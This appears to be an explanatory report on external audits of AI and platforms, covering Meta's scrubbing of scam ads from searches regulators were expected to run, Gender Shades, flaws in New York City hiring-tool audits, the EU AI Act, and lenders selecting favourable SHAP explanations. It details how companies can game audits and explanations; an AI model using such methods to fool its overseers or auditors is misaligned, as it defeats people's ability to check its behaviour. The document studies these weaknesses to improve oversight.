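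Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to check how well the company kept out scams, such as fake celebrity endorsements. According to internal documents that Reuters reported on 31 December 2025 (reprinted as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, 2026), Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing this everywhere would cost about $2 billion and reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

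Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from the library and Meta's platforms. Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the rule, although the Reuters account does not establish that the clean-up was the reason. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, which one document describes as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

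Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that there is nothing misleading about removing scam ads from the library, because the company removes them from its systems too. He said that fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

The deletions were real, as Stone says, but they made the search results a poor measure of how many scam ads remained. If a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and a regulator's usual searches find 500, deleting those 500 brings the regulator's count to zero but leaves 9,500 running. User reports are better evidence because they don't depend on the regulator's keywords. However, the 50% figure comes from Meta and is not specific to Japan.

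The case is relevant because Meta could see the queries and improve the results for those queries alone. Godinot and colleagues cite it as an example of this weakness. They write that Meta scrubbed the results instead of filtering scams systematically, which is slightly stronger than the Reuters account, which also describes a broader crackdown on scam ads in Japan. The case was not a fairness audit, as the regulators did not compare groups or send test cases to a model, and Meta did not falsify any answers.

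A regulator could test for this by comparing its usual searches with new ones. If the new searches find many more scams, Meta has probably cleaned up only the results for the old keywords. The regulator would have to save the results immediately, because Meta also changed the library so that each new search triggers another check of the ads it returns. A random sample of all ads shown in Japan would be a better measure, but the regulator would need Meta's data to draw one.

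### An outside audit that found a real fault

Auditors with limited access can still find a serious fault if the company has no chance to prepare for their queries. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used only the black-box access available to any customer to test commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries for the audit and sorted them by gender and skin type.

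The services' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The auditors chose the test cases and knew the right answers, so they didn't need the companies' data or an explanation of the models.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. The three companies in the first audit had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in that audit, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. The difference suggests that the first audit prompted at least some of the improvement. But the second audit used the same photographs, so the services may have improved mainly on pictures of this kind.

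### New York's law on hiring tools

Hiring software is harder to test from outside, because applicants usually see only their own results and nobody has a list of right answers. Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has therefore required employers to get an independent audit every year if they use certain automated tools to select candidates. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

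For each sex, race and combination of the two, the audit reports an impact ratio, which is the disparate impact ratio measured against the group with the highest selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early check in which 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

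### What a missing audit can prove

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have hidden the report somewhere on their websites or still have been looking for an auditor.

An employer may also have decided that the law did not apply to its tool. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one needs an audit. An outsider can't observe how much weight a hiring manager gives a score.

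*Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing report is a violation. The share of the 391 employers that broke the law by not publishing an audit could be anywhere from zero to 95%. Evidence that an employer used a scoring tool would make a missing audit more suspicious, but an investigator would still have to establish how the employer used the score.

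The published reports may also be unrepresentative. *Null Compliance* calculates a maximum fine of $547,500 for a year of non-compliance, or $1,500 a day, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer with a bad result therefore has a reason to withhold it, or to decide that its tool falls outside the law. This could help explain why nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8.

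### What the published audits measured

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected every audit its search could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list and some employers replace old reports with new ones at the same web address. The audits covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though some of that software probably falls outside the law.

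In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because that study counted individual ratios rather than audits. Of its 386 ratios, which came from 13 distinct reports, 96% were above 0.8. The remaining 4% is about 15 ratios, or an average of slightly more than one per report. An audit can therefore contain mostly high ratios and still show a possible problem for one group. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, alone or combined with sex.

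Many of the audits would have been unreliable even if every company had been honest. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

The lower limit applies if all the unrecorded applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit applies if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.2.

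Under this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing could actually have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants were distributed among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the share would fall to 28%.

The audit data often had little to do with the employer. The law allows an auditor to pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. An auditor may also use test data if there aren't enough real records. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores are on average the same for every group, so this method would produce a good ratio for almost any tool, however biased.

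The prescribed measure can also miss bias that the employer's own cut-off creates. For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few percent. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 45% of the lower-scoring group and 55% of the higher-scoring group score above the overall median, so the published audit would report a ratio of 0.82, above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of all candidates, the ratio between the groups' interview rates is about 0.6.

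Gerchick and colleagues found these faults using only public documents. The faults are in the audits, so they don't show whether any of the tools discriminated.

### How the city checked the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. According to a law firm's summary of the review, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of these may involve the same employer, and they are only potential problems, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few close calls.

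The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's telephone helpline never reached it. Applicants would also struggle to know when to complain, since an employer that ignores the law doesn't tell them about the tool. A small number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, WilmerHale says it expects tougher enforcement under a new commissioner with more staff and a new analytics division. It also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. Subpoenas could resolve many cases that outsiders can't, because the department could ask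 an employer directly which tools it uses and how.

### Who chooses the auditor, the data and the access

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against attacks such as poisoning and adversarial inputs. But the article sets no maximum attack success rate and does not require testing with adaptive attacks. Unless technical standards require more, a provider might try to satisfy the article with a static test like those that Nasr and colleagues found misleading.

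Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that used the high-risk system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require feature attribution or any other specific technical method.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as toys. The right to an explanation also applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little practical use before December 2027.

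Godinot and colleagues list the Act among laws that increasingly require external assessments. For most of the sensitive uses, however, the provider may assess its own system without an outside auditor. The main exception is biometric systems, some of which need an independent assessment. The company has a large part in the choices under New York's law too:

| Legal duty | Who chooses the auditor | Who chooses the data | Access |
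|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer and its auditor, within the rules | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Usually no outside auditor | The provider | Authorities can demand documents and training data, and source code if those are not enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No auditor | No audit set, since the duty concerns one decision | The person affected receives only an explanation |

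New York City requires the auditor to be independent of the employer. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor, or whoever sets professional standards, decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most employers also rent their tools from vendors. *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's system and training data, so an auditor may lack white-box access even when the employer cooperates.

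An employer can also choose an auditor with a lenient reputation. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that said tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may be lenient, or employers may not publish the failures.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. Such a register could make bad auditors easier to identify, but it would not by itself stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor on it.

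Illinois's House Bill 3773, an amendment to the state's human rights law, has been in force since January 2026. It forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and requires them to tell employees about its use (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Unlike New York's law, it limits the outcome, but it does not oblige employers to publish figures that would help a rejected applicant prove discrimination.

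Federal law may restrict some of these efforts. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes a draft bill, made public in June 2026, that would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The ban might block a state law requiring developers to audit their models during training, but it would probably leave in place rules on how employers use finished tools.

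### Explanations from a company with opposed interests

A right to an explanation is useful only if the company has to give an informative one. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post hoc explanations can't meet this requirement. A developer looking for bugs in a model wants a faithful explanation. But a lender explaining a rejection usually wants the decision to stand, while the applicant wants grounds to challenge it.

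Their argument depends on how much choice the lender has. A complex model has no single correct post hoc explanation, because different methods, and different settings of the same method, give different answers. The lender controls these choices as well as the model, so it can generate several explanations and give the applicant the one that suits it best. The applicant can't prove this explanation wrong, because an accepted method did produce it.

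Even a linear model leaves room for this. Suppose a lender's score is the applicant's income in thousands of dollars plus four times the number of years in their current job. An applicant with an income of 30 and two years in the job scores 38, and the lender rejects her. SHAP explains the score by comparing her with the average of a reference group:

| Reference group | Average income | Average years in job | Effect of income | Effect of years in job |
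|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 3 | −10 | −4 |
| Approved applicants with similar incomes | 32 | 6 | −2 | −16 |

Both explanations are arithmetically correct, but the first gives income as the main reason and the second gives time in the job. A lender that feared an age discrimination complaint might prefer the first, because young people have had less time to stay in any job. It would not need to falsify anything or, as in the attack by Slack and colleagues, deploy a second model.

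Bordt and colleagues add that checking an explanation requires access to the model. An examiner with that access could test the decisions directly and would not need the company's explanation.

### Whether rules could make explanations useful

The law can take the choice of explanation method and reference group away from lenders. A regulator could prescribe both and require each lender to keep a copy of its model. If every lender had to compare rejected applicants with all applicants, for example, none could switch to a more convenient group. Authorities could then recalculate a random sample of explanations and fine lenders whose figures didn't match.

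Prescribing an explanation method and recalculating the results would deal with selective but honest explanations much better than with deliberate deception. A lender that knew the prescribed method could build a model for which it gave misleading explanations. Recalculation would reproduce those explanations, so the authority would also have to inspect the deployed system. Bordt and colleagues could then fairly say that the authority was relying mainly on the inspection to detect deception.

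Their argument is weaker for the applicant, who can't inspect the model or run a fairness audit. A specific claim that somebody else can check would help her. For example, the lender might have to state that it would have approved her at an income of $45,000 with everything else unchanged. The lender could still choose which statement of this kind to give her, and might avoid mentioning her time in the job. But an authority could check the statement with a single query to the preserved model, and if it were false, she would have grounds for a complaint.
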